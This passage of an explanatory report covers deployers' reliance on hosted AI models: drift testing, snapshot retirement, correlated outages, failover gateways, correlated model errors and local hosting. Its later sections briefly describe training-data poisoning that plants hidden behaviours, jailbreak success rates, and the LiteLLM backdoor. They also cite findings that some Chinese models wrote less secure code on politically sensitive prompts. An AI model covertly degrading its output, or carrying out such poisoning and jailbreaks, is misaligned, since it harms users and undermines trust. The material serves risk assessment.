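Another method looks for any change in the model's text, whether or not it is an error. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin introduced it in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). The tester collects several replies to each prompt from a reference copy of the model and from the API, and measures how similar the replies are, for example by counting the positions at which two replies have the same character. If both sets come from the same model, replies from different sets should be about as similar as replies from the same set. The test statistic is

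D = S(A, A) + S(B, B) − 2 × S(A, B)

where S is the average similarity between replies from the two sets in brackets. Suppose that replies within set A match at 42% of positions and replies within set B at 40%, but that replies from different sets match at only 35%. Then D = 0.42 + 0.40 − 0.70 = 0.12. To find out whether chance could explain this, the tester can shuffle the replies between the two sets many times and see how often D comes out as large.

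Gao, Liang and Guestrin altered open-weight models, for example by quantising them or training them further, and checked whether a statistical test could detect the change from the models' replies. With an average of ten replies per prompt, the test typically caught the alteration about three times in four (a median power of 77%). They then tested 31 commercial endpoints that served four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Replies from 11 of them differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had released. The test cannot show whether those replies were worse, or whether the provider had changed the model on purpose.

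Customers of OpenAI or Anthropic have no copy of the weights to use as a reference, but they can save a set of replies on the day they approve a model and compare later replies with that set. This could reveal a change since that day, but not a fault that was already there.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), by Will Cai and colleagues, later found that tests using only a model's text output are unreliable when a provider makes a subtle change, such as quantising the model, or sends only some requests to a substitute. Log probabilities gave stronger evidence where they were available. The tracking method of Chauvin and colleagues uses them and is also far cheaper, but GPT-6 Astra's API doesn't return log probabilities, so its customers have to rely on text.

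A practical system could use both kinds of test. Comparing replies is cheap and needs no marking, so the deployer can do it often. When the comparison indicates a change, the deployer can run the larger test of real tasks to find out whether the change does harm.

### How long a snapshot lasts and what it costs to keep

A deployer that pins a version eventually has to switch to another. The table gives the approximate time from the date in a snapshot's name to its shutdown date, according to OpenAI and to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*.

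| Snapshot | Shutdown date | Lifetime (months) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 26 March 2026 | 36 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 23 October 2026 | 40 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 23 October 2026 | 29 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 3, February 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 3, March 2024 | 20 April 2026 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 |
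| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 |

Lifetimes seem to be getting shorter, but the table exaggerates the trend. It includes only snapshots with a shutdown date, and a 2025 model that already has one is bound to have a short life. Providers do have a reason to retire models early, because the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to the number served, according to Anthropic. Microsoft retires most models 18 months after launch and grants no extensions, while OpenAI may sell a customer dedicated capacity to keep using a model.

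A pinned version keeps its flaws. The deployer misses improvements in accuracy and resistance to misuse, and may also pay more. In September 2026, GPT-6 Sol cost half as much per token as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

A deployer that stays pinned for longer also faces a bigger change when it switches models. OpenAI's suggested substitute for the June 2023 version of GPT-4 is GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out three years later. The deployer may have to change its software as well as retest it. For example, many programs set a model's "temperature", which controls how randomly it chooses its words. Claude models from 4.7 onwards reject any temperature but the default, and the version of Anthropic's API dated 21 October 2026 rejects the setting altogether.

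The notice period may be too short to validate a replacement model. If a scribe vendor needs three months to validate a model and starts when Anthropic gives 60 days' notice, it will finish about a month after the old model stops. It could avoid the gap by testing each new version soon after release. Public agencies may have even less time, because Microsoft's government clouds typically offer one version of a model at a time, with a 30-day overlap when a new one arrives.

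When deployers pin different versions, a fault in the newest weights affects only those that have adopted them. But when a provider retires an old version, every system still pinned to it can fail at once. The automation company Make told its customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow still using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date. Some of those customers may never have dealt with Anthropic directly.

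Microsoft lets deployers on its standard service choose whether the service stops or switches automatically to the current default version when a pinned version expires. When Microsoft retired two older versions of GPT-4o on 31 March 2026, it moved standard deployments to GPT-5.1. For a medical scribe, stopping is probably safer, because doctors will notice missing notes and can type their own. For a customer-service chatbot, switching to an untested model might be better than stopping, if someone checks its answers closely for the first few days.

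## Does a second provider protect against the failure of the first?

Version pinning doesn't protect against outages, so some deployers also sign up with a competing provider and switch their requests to it when their usual model is down. How much this helps depends mainly on how often both providers are down at the same time.

Suppose two providers are each down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If they fail independently, both are down at once for 0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025 of the time, or about 13 minutes a year. But if a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from something they share, such as a cloud company that both rent from, the overlap rises to about 4.6 hours a year.

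Engineers call this calculation the beta-factor model. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* explains that it divides a component's failures into a share β with a common cause and a remainder that strikes each component at random. Applied to downtime, the formula is

U = β × Q + [(1 − β) × Q]²

where Q is the share of time that one provider is down and U is the share of time that both are. With Q = 0.005 and β = 0.1, the shared part comes to 4.4 hours a year and the independent part to about 11 minutes. Shared causes already account for most of the remaining downtime when β is only a little over half a percent.

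A third provider would remove almost all of those 11 minutes but none of the 4.4 hours. The model is too pessimistic here, because it assumes that a shared cause always stops every provider, when a real one might leave the third running. Still, a deployer usually gains more from a backup that shares few suppliers with the main provider than from having more backups.

According to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, the nuclear industry led the study of such failures, starting with an American reactor safety study in 1975. Safety engineers now often estimate β with a checklist that covers a system's design, operation and maintenance. Nobody seems to have measured β for AI providers, so the value of one tenth used here is an assumption. The best evidence comes from days when several providers failed at once.

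### What happened on 3 September 2026

On the morning of Thursday 3 September, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had outages within a few hours. The table gives Pacific time.

| Service | Start | End | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 | 9:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 6:30 | 10:05 | An outage at a data centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 | 8:17 or 9:55 | A routing error |

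Anthropic's errors were mostly in its larger models. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's status notices, lists several versions of Mythos, Fable and Opus as affected. Anthropic identified the cause within 15 minutes of its first notice but needed more than two hours to deploy a fix. Grok failed on the web, in its apps and on X, and its API failed in two American regions.

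OpenAI gave two different accounts of how long its outage lasted. A spokesperson told WIRED that the routing error began at about 7:43 and that a solution was in place by about 8:17, about 34 minutes later. But according to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), OpenAI's status page first reported the problem at 7:58, announced a mitigation at 8:50 and closed the incident at 9:55. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) treats the status entry as a second period of errors. Both accounts could also describe a single fault that the early fix only partly resolved.

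The difference affects how long customers had no working alternative. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated that all three services had problems at the same time for 93 minutes, from the start of OpenAI's outage at 7:43 to Claude's recovery at 9:16. If OpenAI's outage ended at 8:17, the overlap was 34 minutes.

For deployers, the overlap may have been smaller still. OpenAI's notice covered ChatGPT and Codex but not its API, so a scribe vendor that switched from Claude to OpenAI's API that morning might have had no trouble. People who used the finished products were worst affected. Duke OIT's *AI* (2026), a notice from Duke University's computing department, first warned of problems with ChatGPT, Codex and other software that relies on OpenAI's models. At 8:29 Pacific time, about two hours after Anthropic's first notice, it added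 that Claude was having problems too.

Google's Gemini also saw a sharp rise in user complaints and failed API requests between about 7:45 and 8:15, according to *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (Tauschek, 2026), but Google recorded no incident.

### Did the three outages have a common cause?

Many people first suspected that a shared cloud or network company was at fault. Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were operating normally and that any report otherwise was incorrect. Microsoft's public dashboard for its Azure cloud showed no broad fault, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, and Amazon reported none either.

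The data centre in Memphis is a more plausible link between Claude and Grok. Grok's maker, xAI, is now part of SpaceX and is also called SpaceXAI. It apologised for the Memphis outage to Grok's users and to "our impacted compute partners" (Engadget, *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*, 2026). It did not name those partners, but Anthropic is one of its largest tenants. According to SpaceX's stock market filing, quoted by Willison (2026), the rent is $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity in two data centres, Colossus and Colossus II.

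But Grok and Claude may not run in the same building. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX rented out the first Colossus after technical trouble connecting it to its other data centres. SpaceXAI did not say which building failed. Anthropic also rents capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and has not blamed an outside company.

Claude's and Grok's outages began within seven minutes of each other, which suggests a shared cause but does not prove one. By one outside count, Claude had nine incidents in September and 44 in July. At those rates, the chance that a Claude incident would begin within seven minutes of any given Grok outage is between 0.3% and 1.4%. That is low, but over a year with many outages such a coincidence would not be extraordinary. The loss of some rented chips would also explain why Claude's larger models, which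 need the most computing power, had the most trouble, but so would a fault in Anthropic's own software for those models.

OpenAI's involvement needs less explanation, because it had 40 incidents in September by the same count. If these were spread evenly over the month, the chance of at least one starting between 6:23 and 10:05 on a given morning would be about 18%. Most of the 40 were smaller than this one, but incidents are more common during American business hours. Some users on X suggested that people who could not reach Claude or Grok had overloaded ChatGPT. OpenAI attributed its outage to a routing error and did not mention extra traffic or rule it out.

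No one has established a common cause for the three outages. The Claude and Grok outages may well have shared a cause, but the timing of OpenAI's could easily have been a coincidence.

### Suppliers that rival providers share

The causes of two failures in late 2025 are much better documented. In October, Amazon's cloud failed in its busiest region, in northern Virginia. Two automatic processes updated a database service's network address in the wrong order and left it empty. Programs could no longer find the database, and the fault spread to other Amazon services that relied on it, including those that start new servers and check users' identities. Tauschek writes that the outage lasted more than 14 hours and disrupted ChatGPT. The AI search company Perplexity also went down and blamed Amazon's cloud.

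In November, Cloudflare changed the permissions on one of its databases, which doubled the size of a file it uses to recognise automated visitors. Cloudflare distributes this file throughout its network, and the software that handles traffic crashed when it read the larger version. The main disruption lasted just over three hours. ChatGPT and Claude were among the many websites that people had trouble reaching, even though their makers are competitors and their models were not at fault.

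The Cloudflare failure is a rough check on whether β = 0.1 is realistic. It lasted three hours, which is 7% of the 44 hours a year that each provider is down in the earlier example, so one such shared failure a year could bring β close to a tenth. This is only an illustration, because a failure at the network edge doesn't necessarily stop every API request, and some years may have no such failure.

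A second supplier may also depend on the first. When Google's identity check crashed in June 2025, Cloudflare lost a storage service that relied on a supplier affected by the crash. Tauschek reports that several Cloudflare products then failed for almost two and a half hours, including Workers AI, which hosts AI models for customers. A deployer that used Google's models with Workers AI as a backup could have lost both.

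Deployers cannot always find such links in advance. OpenAI blamed its outage of 23 July 2026 on network maintenance at "an infrastructure provider", whose automatic protection against attacks then caused a second wave of disruption. A deployer would need to know the company and region to check whether its backup provider rents there too. Before signing a contract, it can ask both providers to list their main suppliers and regions, but providers often change these arrangements. Anthropic began renting from SpaceX only in May 2026, and either side can end the lease with 90 days' notice.

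### How failover works and why it fails

A gateway usually handles failover. It sends each request to the main provider first. If the request returns an error or takes longer than a set time, the gateway may try again before sending it to the backup. After several failures in a row, a "circuit breaker" stops the gateway from trying the main provider for a few minutes. Without one, a doctor might wait through three 60-second attempts for every note before the backup received it.

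The gateway also translates the request into the backup API's format. This can fail on small details, such as the temperature setting, which recent Claude models reject. If a vendor's requests to an OpenAI model included that setting and the gateway passed it on unchanged, the vendor's Claude backup would reject every request.

Even if the request goes through, the backup may answer differently. Developers adjust their instructions over months to suit one model. Given the same instructions, another model may arrange a note differently, leave out a heading, or use a format that the hospital's software can't read. It may also refuse requests that the main model accepts. A deployer therefore has to test the backup as thoroughly as the main model, and test it again whenever either provider retires a version.

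An untested backup can lead to as much downtime as a fault that takes down both providers. If a deployer's main provider is down for 44 hours a year and switching to the backup works in only nine outages out of ten, the deployer still has about 4.4 hours of downtime a year.

Ticong recommends removing the main model from a workflow before an outage and checking whether staff can finish the same task with the backup, without requesting new access, rewriting prompts or waiting for an engineer. A deployer can also send, for example, 5% of its ordinary requests to the backup all year, which would reveal expired keys and changed formats early. Traffic to the backup would still rise twentyfold during an outage, so its quota has to allow for that.

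Agents are harder to switch to a backup provider than chatbots. An agent may have spent several minutes reading files, sending messages and changing records when its provider fails. If the backup starts the task over, it may repeat a message or payment. Tauschek advises saving the agent's progress at regular points and designing its actions so that repeating one has no further effect. For example, a payment system can give each payment a unique number and ignore any number it has already processed.

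A deployer can avoid most differences in behaviour by keeping a second host for the same model instead of a second model. Several cloud companies sell the same Claude models as Anthropic, and they were mostly unaffected by Anthropic's three serving faults of August 2025. But a second host does not protect against a fault in the weights, and if a government bans the model, it will probably disappear from every host.

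A second company's model is more useful against a ban. In June 2026, while still removing Claude, the Pentagon announced that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider", according to Fortune (2026). By then it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other companies' models. But two American providers are subject to the same government, so an order covering every model above a certain ability could stop both.

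### When everyone switches at once

Failover, like the banks' exit plans, can overload the provider that is still working if many customers switch at once. Automatic retries make the shortage of capacity worse.

Suppose a provider normally receives 100 requests a second and can handle 120. A rival fails, and 50 more arrive every second. The provider has to reject 30 of the 150, or one in five. If every program immediately retries a rejected request up to three times, the number of attempts climbs to about 360 a second, three times what the provider can handle. It could in theory still answer 120, but it would probably answer fewer, because rejecting requests takes work and its servers may spend time answering requests that have already timed out.

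OpenAI had a problem of this kind inside its own systems in July 2026. OpenAI writes that when cloud maintenance made one regional copy of a database unavailable, the remaining copies could not handle the full workload. The failures also made its cache of recent data less effective, which increased the load further.

Evidence that customers of one AI company have overloaded another is much weaker. In early June 2024, ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity all went down on the same morning. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) attributed Perplexity's failure to a surge in requests. People leaving ChatGPT could have caused that surge, but it might have had another cause.

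Deployers can reduce the danger by waiting longer between attempts, limiting the number of retries, and sending only urgent work to the backup. A scribe vendor could keep recordings during an outage and write the notes later, so that its requests don't compete with an emergency service's. But each deployer has little reason to hold back on its own, because the first to arrive get the spare capacity. Providers can avoid this problem by setting limits for all deployers.

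### The gateway is a new single point of failure

Every request passes through the gateway, so if it fails, neither provider can be reached. A gateway that is available 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, about twice the 4.6 hours during which both providers are down in the earlier example. Total downtime would be about 13 hours, still far less than the 44 with a single provider, but the gateway would cause most of it. A deployer can run several copies of the gateway on different machines, though a faulty update could stop all of them.

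A gateway also holds the secret keys for every provider it uses, so an intruder who breaks into it can access all those accounts. On 24 March 2026 someone published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, on PyPI, the public site where developers download Python software. Schaumann (2026), in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, warned that the code stole credentials and installed a backdoor. The AI contractor Mercor was one of the victims.

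LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists the two versions as 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. The company believes the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner it ran automatically when building releases. Customers who used LiteLLM's official packaged image were safe because the image pins each component's version and did not use the malicious release. Pinning protected these customers better than it protects users of a hosted model, because they had their own copy of the software.

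Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM says PyPI blocked them after about 40 minutes. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026), an alert to British health organisations, lists the upload at 10:39 UTC and the block at 13:38, almost three hours later. Deployers checking whether they installed one should assume the longer period. LiteLLM (2026) later reported that the affected packages had been deleted by 16:00 and that a check of its last 20 versions, which an outside security firm reviewed, found no sign of tampering.

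Deleting the packages did not disable stolen keys. A deployer that had installed one of the packages needed to cancel its keys at every provider and issue new ones. Cancelling them all before the replacements were ready would have cut it off from both its main provider and its backup. An intruder with lasting access to a gateway could also read or alter the answers from both providers, though no published account describes altered answers in this case.

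A small deployer may be safer writing a few lines of its own code to call two APIs directly. That code has fewer features, but it also relies on far fewer outside components that somebody could tamper with. The deployer still needs to store the two API keys in separate places, or one break-in will expose both.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Failover to a second provider starts when a request fails, so it doesn't protect against an answer that arrives on time but is wrong. A deployer can instead send the same question to two models and have a person check the cases where they disagree. This catches an error only if the other model doesn't make the same one.

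In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models make the same mistake, using many models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong. They used only these questions so that two models would not count as similar merely because both are usually right.

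| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

The percentages are lower on HuggingFace because most of its questions had ten possible answers, while Helm's had four. Every pair of models on HuggingFace, and 97.5% of pairs on Helm, agreed more often than they would have by guessing at random.

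Using models from different companies did little to prevent shared errors. When two models both got a question wrong, coming from the same company made them only 2.2 percentage points more likely to give the same answer on Helm, and 6.6 on HuggingFace, after Kim and colleagues allowed for the models' accuracy and other features. On Helm, accuracy had a larger effect than company. The study's estimates imply that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would choose the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions both got wrong. Deployers are most likely to buy models this accurate. One Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection.

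Random guessing is a low standard for comparison. The researchers acknowledge that some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and good models may agree because they have ruled out the implausible ones. Question sets of this kind also contain some wrong official answers, so two models that both answer such a question correctly would count as making the same mistake. The true link is therefore probably weaker than 60% against 33% suggests, but these two effects are unlikely to explain all of such a large difference.

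Comparing two models can still be useful despite these results. Suppose each model gets 10% of questions wrong. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on 1% of questions and, with three wrong answers to choose from, would give the same wrong answer on about 0.3%. If they instead tended to fail on the same questions, they might both be wrong on 5% and agree on 60% of those, giving the same wrong answer on 3%. A deployer that had assumed independence would miss nine times as many errors as it expected, but the comparison would still expose 70% of the main model's mistakes.

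Shared errors make one model less reliable as a grader of another. When Kim and colleagues used an accurate model's answers as the answer key, weaker models scored too high, because any mistake they shared with that model was marked correct. The overrating was often greater when both models came from the same company. A scribe vendor that uses a second model to approve its notes should therefore also have clinicians check a sample of the approved notes.

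An accidental fault that one company introduces in an update or in its serving stack is less likely to appear in a rival's model at the same time. When Claude began putting stray Thai and Chinese characters into English answers in August 2025, a comparison with another company's model would have shown a sudden rise in disagreements. A second provider may offer less protection against text planted on the public web, because several companies may train on it.

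Shared mistakes also matter beyond a single deployer. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan studied what happens when many organisations rely on the same algorithm. In farming, one disease can destroy a whole region's crop if every field grows the same variety. They showed that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even without such a disaster. If two firms hire from the same applicants, one after the other, and use the same ranking, an applicant wrongly placed near the bottom has no chance at either firm. If the second firm makes its own ranking, it may find the person the first one missed. Each firm can be right to prefer the shared algorithm because it is more accurate, yet together they may hire worse people than if each had used its own less accurate method.

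Kim and colleagues tested this idea by having 20 models rate 60 real résumés for 30 jobs. In one simulation, each of 20 firms interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If the firms had ranked people at random, about 0.3% would have received no interviews. When each firm used a different language model, about 20% received none. Some of these people may have been unsuited to the job, so the figure does not measure how many the models rejected unfairly.

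Other results from the same simulations were more favourable to similar models. When all firms used one model, the applicants who got offers had more of them and ended up at firms they liked better. Firms did best when they used the newest model from each of several companies, and worst when they all used the same model. The newest models made more similar mistakes than a random selection, but in that test their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. A deployer choosing a backup therefore has little reason to accept a clearly worse model just because it is different.

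## Does running a model locally remove the dependence?

A deployer that uses two providers still depends on companies that can change or switch off their models. It can avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own computers, but it then has to do the provider's work itself.

### Who controls the model

Two arrangements fall between a hosted model and a local one. A deployer can rent an open-weight model from a cloud company, which runs it much as OpenAI runs GPT-6. A provider can also install a closed model, whose weights it does not publish, on the customer's premises. Google sells a version of Gemini for customers' own data centres, and the military's copy of Claude gave the Pentagon similar control.

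| Arrangement | Who can stop it | Who can change it | Who repairs it | Who can inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted closed model | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider (the deployer sees only answers) |
| Open-weight model rented from a cloud host | Host, but the deployer can move to another | Host changes the serving stack, deployer chooses the weights | Host repairs the service, anyone can retrain the weights | Anyone can examine the weights, only the host the serving stack |
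| Open-weight model on the deployer's machines | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |
| Closed model on the customer's premises | Customer, and the provider if the licence or software allows it | Provider makes new versions, customer installs them | Customer repairs the machines, only the provider can retrain the model | Customer can test it but perhaps not read the weights |

Renting an open-weight model does not prevent outages, because the host's servers can fail like any provider's, but the deployer can leave the host and take the model along. Amazon released its open-weight model Ergo on 1 December 2026. Customers can rent it through Amazon's Bedrock service or download the weights and run them on their own hardware, according to *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026). If Bedrock dropped Ergo, a customer could keep using the same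 weights elsewhere. It would still have to retest its product, because hosts run the same weights differently, and check that the licence allows the new arrangement.

A closed model on the customer's premises keeps working when the provider's service fails. How well it protects against withdrawal depends on the contract. If the licence key expires each year, the provider can disable the model by refusing to renew it. The customer also cannot retrain the model if the provider stops maintaining it.

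Governments can restrict all four arrangements, but some more quickly than others. The June 2026 order cut off every user of Fable 5 because one company controlled every copy. To stop the use of a downloaded model, a government would have to reach each organisation that has a copy. Most hospitals and banks would obey such an order, but they would probably have some time to argue about it or find a replacement.

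### How far behind open-weight models are

The best open-weight models are about three to seven months behind the best hosted ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026 on its index of many benchmarks. The lag was longer in some fields. In cybersecurity, the leading open-weight model was six to seven months behind in October, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

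A few months can matter a little or a lot, depending on the task. The table shows results that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo. It includes Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral released in October.

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | Mistral Large 4 | Best hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA (professional work) | 89.0 | 86.2 | 86.7 | 90.8 |
| DeepSWE (programming) | 77.9 | 74.2 | 59.1 | 75.2 |
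| Amazon's private programming tasks | 58.6 | 65.4 | 39.4 | 85.3 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 35.7 | 21.3 | 3.1 | 70.2 |
| Amazon's private very long tasks | 13.1 | 20.5 | 7.5 | 72.6 |

The difference hardly matters on ordinary professional work, but on very long tasks the best hosted model scores more than three times as high as Ergo. Kimi beat every hosted model on DeepSWE, a public test, but trailed by almost 27 points on Amazon's private programming tasks. Its developers may have tuned it, deliberately or not, to the kind of problem that public tests contain. Amazon's tasks could also happen to suit Ergo, since Amazon wrote them and nobody else can check them. A deployer should therefore put little trust in either test's scores until it has tried the models on its own work.

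Open-weight models are usually cheaper. In September, the best open-weight model scored three points below the closed leader on a widely used index, at 60% of the price, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Amazon's open-weight model Ergo costs $1.41 per task on the company's private programming test. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) puts that at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, the hosted model with the highest score.

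But Ergo fails about 35% of those tasks and Opus about 15%. Ergo saves nearly $13 a task in fees and adds about 20 failures per 100 tasks, so the saving disappears if redoing a failed task by hand takes more than about $64 of a programmer's time, which is perhaps an hour's work.

### What it would cost a hospital group

Suppose a hospital group writes 100,000 notes a month with a scribe and wants to run a model the size of Ergo on its own servers. Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). At one byte each, the weights take up 1,100 gigabytes. A server with eight 192-gigabyte chips has 1,536 gigabytes, which leaves some memory for requests. The group buys a second server as a spare. Server prices change a lot with supply, so the amounts below are round assumptions, not quoted prices.

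| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Two servers | $500,000 each, replaced after four years | $250,000 |
| Electricity and cooling | 15 kilowatts each, 15 cents per kilowatt-hour | $39,000 |
| Two engineers | $200,000 each, including overheads | $400,000 |
| Total | | $689,000 |

GPT-6 Astra costs 8 cents a request for a note of typical length, so the group would pay $96,000 a year for the hosted model. Local hosting costs about seven times as much, and more than half of that is for staff. The group would break even at around 720,000 notes a month, if its two servers could keep up at busy times. A large bank that already has a data centre and the engineers it needs could break even at a much lower volume.

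The extra money buys less reliability than one might expect. In 2024 Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips. At that rate, an eight-chip server would be interrupted about once every nine months. If each repair took three days, the server would work about 99% of the time. Many of Meta's interruptions needed only a restart, which would take far less than three days, but a hospital waiting for a spare part could easily be without its server for that long.

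One server at 99% would be down for 88 hours a year, but the spare helps a great deal. With a tenth of the downtime due to shared causes, such as a power cut or a bad software update, the beta-factor formula gives

U = 0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0011

or about 9.5 hours a year. At their early September rates, Anthropic's API would be down for about 44 hours a year and OpenAI's for about five. A well-run pair of local servers could therefore be more reliable than one leading API and less reliable than another.

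Even 9.5 hours may be optimistic with only two engineers. A week has 168 hours, so covering all of it takes at least four people working 40 hours each, or five or six allowing for holidays and illness. With two, a fault on Saturday night might wait until Monday. Running the model locally does let the group schedule maintenance for when the clinics are closed.

### What a downloaded model can still get wrong

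If a developer or an outsider has planted a hidden behaviour in the weights, as researchers did by adding 250 poisoned documents to the training data, every download contains it. A deployer that holds the weights can at least search the model's internals for it, but few hospitals employ anyone who could do that. Developers of open-weight models also seldom publish their training data, so deployers usually can't check it for poisoned documents.

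An intruder could also alter the files before they reach the deployer. Some older formats for weights can contain code that runs as soon as someone loads the file. Newer formats hold only numbers, but the files that come with them can still be dangerous. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) describes a flaw in Transformers, a popular program for loading models, that could let a malicious settings file run an attacker's commands. To detect altered files, a deployer can compare each file's hash with the one the developer publishes. It should get the published hash from somewhere other than the download site, since an intruder who replaced the file there could replace the hash too.

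Most open-weight models also come without the filters that providers run around hosted models. In one evaluation that TechRepublic cites, a DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals), while American reference models answered 8%. These figures apply only to the versions tested. Anyone offering such a model to the public would have to build and update their own filters.

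Nobody repairs downloaded models centrally, as providers do with hosted ones. When Anthropic retrained a filter for Fable 5, every customer got the new version the day the model returned. If someone finds a serious flaw in an open-weight model, each deployer has to hear about it, find its copies, and test a corrected version before installing it. Some may not know they have a copy, because a supplier adapted the model and sold it under another name. TechRepublic recommends keeping a list of every model in use, with its source, version, licence, file hashes and owner.

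A thousand hospitals that run the same model locally also share its weaknesses. An attacker can download the model, spend months looking for a prompt that defeats it, and then use that prompt on every hospital. A faulty update would not reach all the hospitals in the same hour, because each one decides when to install it. Choosing different models would spread the risk somewhat, although even models from different companies share many of their mistakes.

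The deployer still needs suppliers. Its servers run on chips that only a few companies design and fewer can manufacture, and a shortage or an export rule could delay a replacement by months. Slashdot names SGLang and vLLM as the most popular programs for running open-weight models, so a fault in either could stop models running at many organisations that have no provider in common. But problems at these suppliers take longer to affect the deployer, because an installed chip keeps working when its maker has an outage, and the deployer can keep the old version of vLLM until it has tested the new one.

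### The House report on Chinese models

Many organisations that download a model choose a Chinese one. On 20 November 2026 John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives, published a report warning against this. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), they had opened their inquiry in April and received documents from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor.

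Airbnb used adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. Anysphere built Composer 2 on a model from Moonshot AI, but this became public only when an independent developer recognised the underlying model. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading site, and that the best American open-weight model ranked tenth in the comparison the House committees used. Ergo came out 11 days after their report, so that ranking is probably out of date.

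In their foreword (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), the chairs compare these models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which spread because it was cheap and worked, but which Congress later had to spend $5 billion to replace. They argue that a model is harder to trace than a radio on a tower because anyone can adapt and rename it. They also note that new licences require some large users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

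The comparison with Huawei is a weak argument about the risk of being cut off. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) points out that a company that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if the developer changes the terms for newer versions. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one model inside a larger system could take up to six months, but it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. That is faster than the Pentagon managed with Claude. The chairs also accept that running a Chinese model in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data to China.

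The chairs' worry about how the models behave is better founded. Bot Mutiny reports that they cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the request mentioned politically sensitive topics. This doesn't prove that anyone planted the behaviour, but customers who don't know which model a product contains cannot test for it. The chairs propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models in a product, which would help with models from any country. They also recommend an American programme to build open-weight models and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure.

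The report appears to have drawn no detailed public rebuttal so far. None of the three companies immediately answered Smalley's request for comment for *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). She quotes Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, who supports the report and expects companies to keep ignoring security in favor of a lower price.

Most of the criticism came earlier and concerned the inquiry or the idea of a general ban:

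- In August Chinese experts called the request to DoorDash politically motivated and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers, according to Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper.
- The report relies partly on a September advisory in which American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models' abilities on an industrial scale. China's foreign ministry called those accusations unfounded, according to Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.
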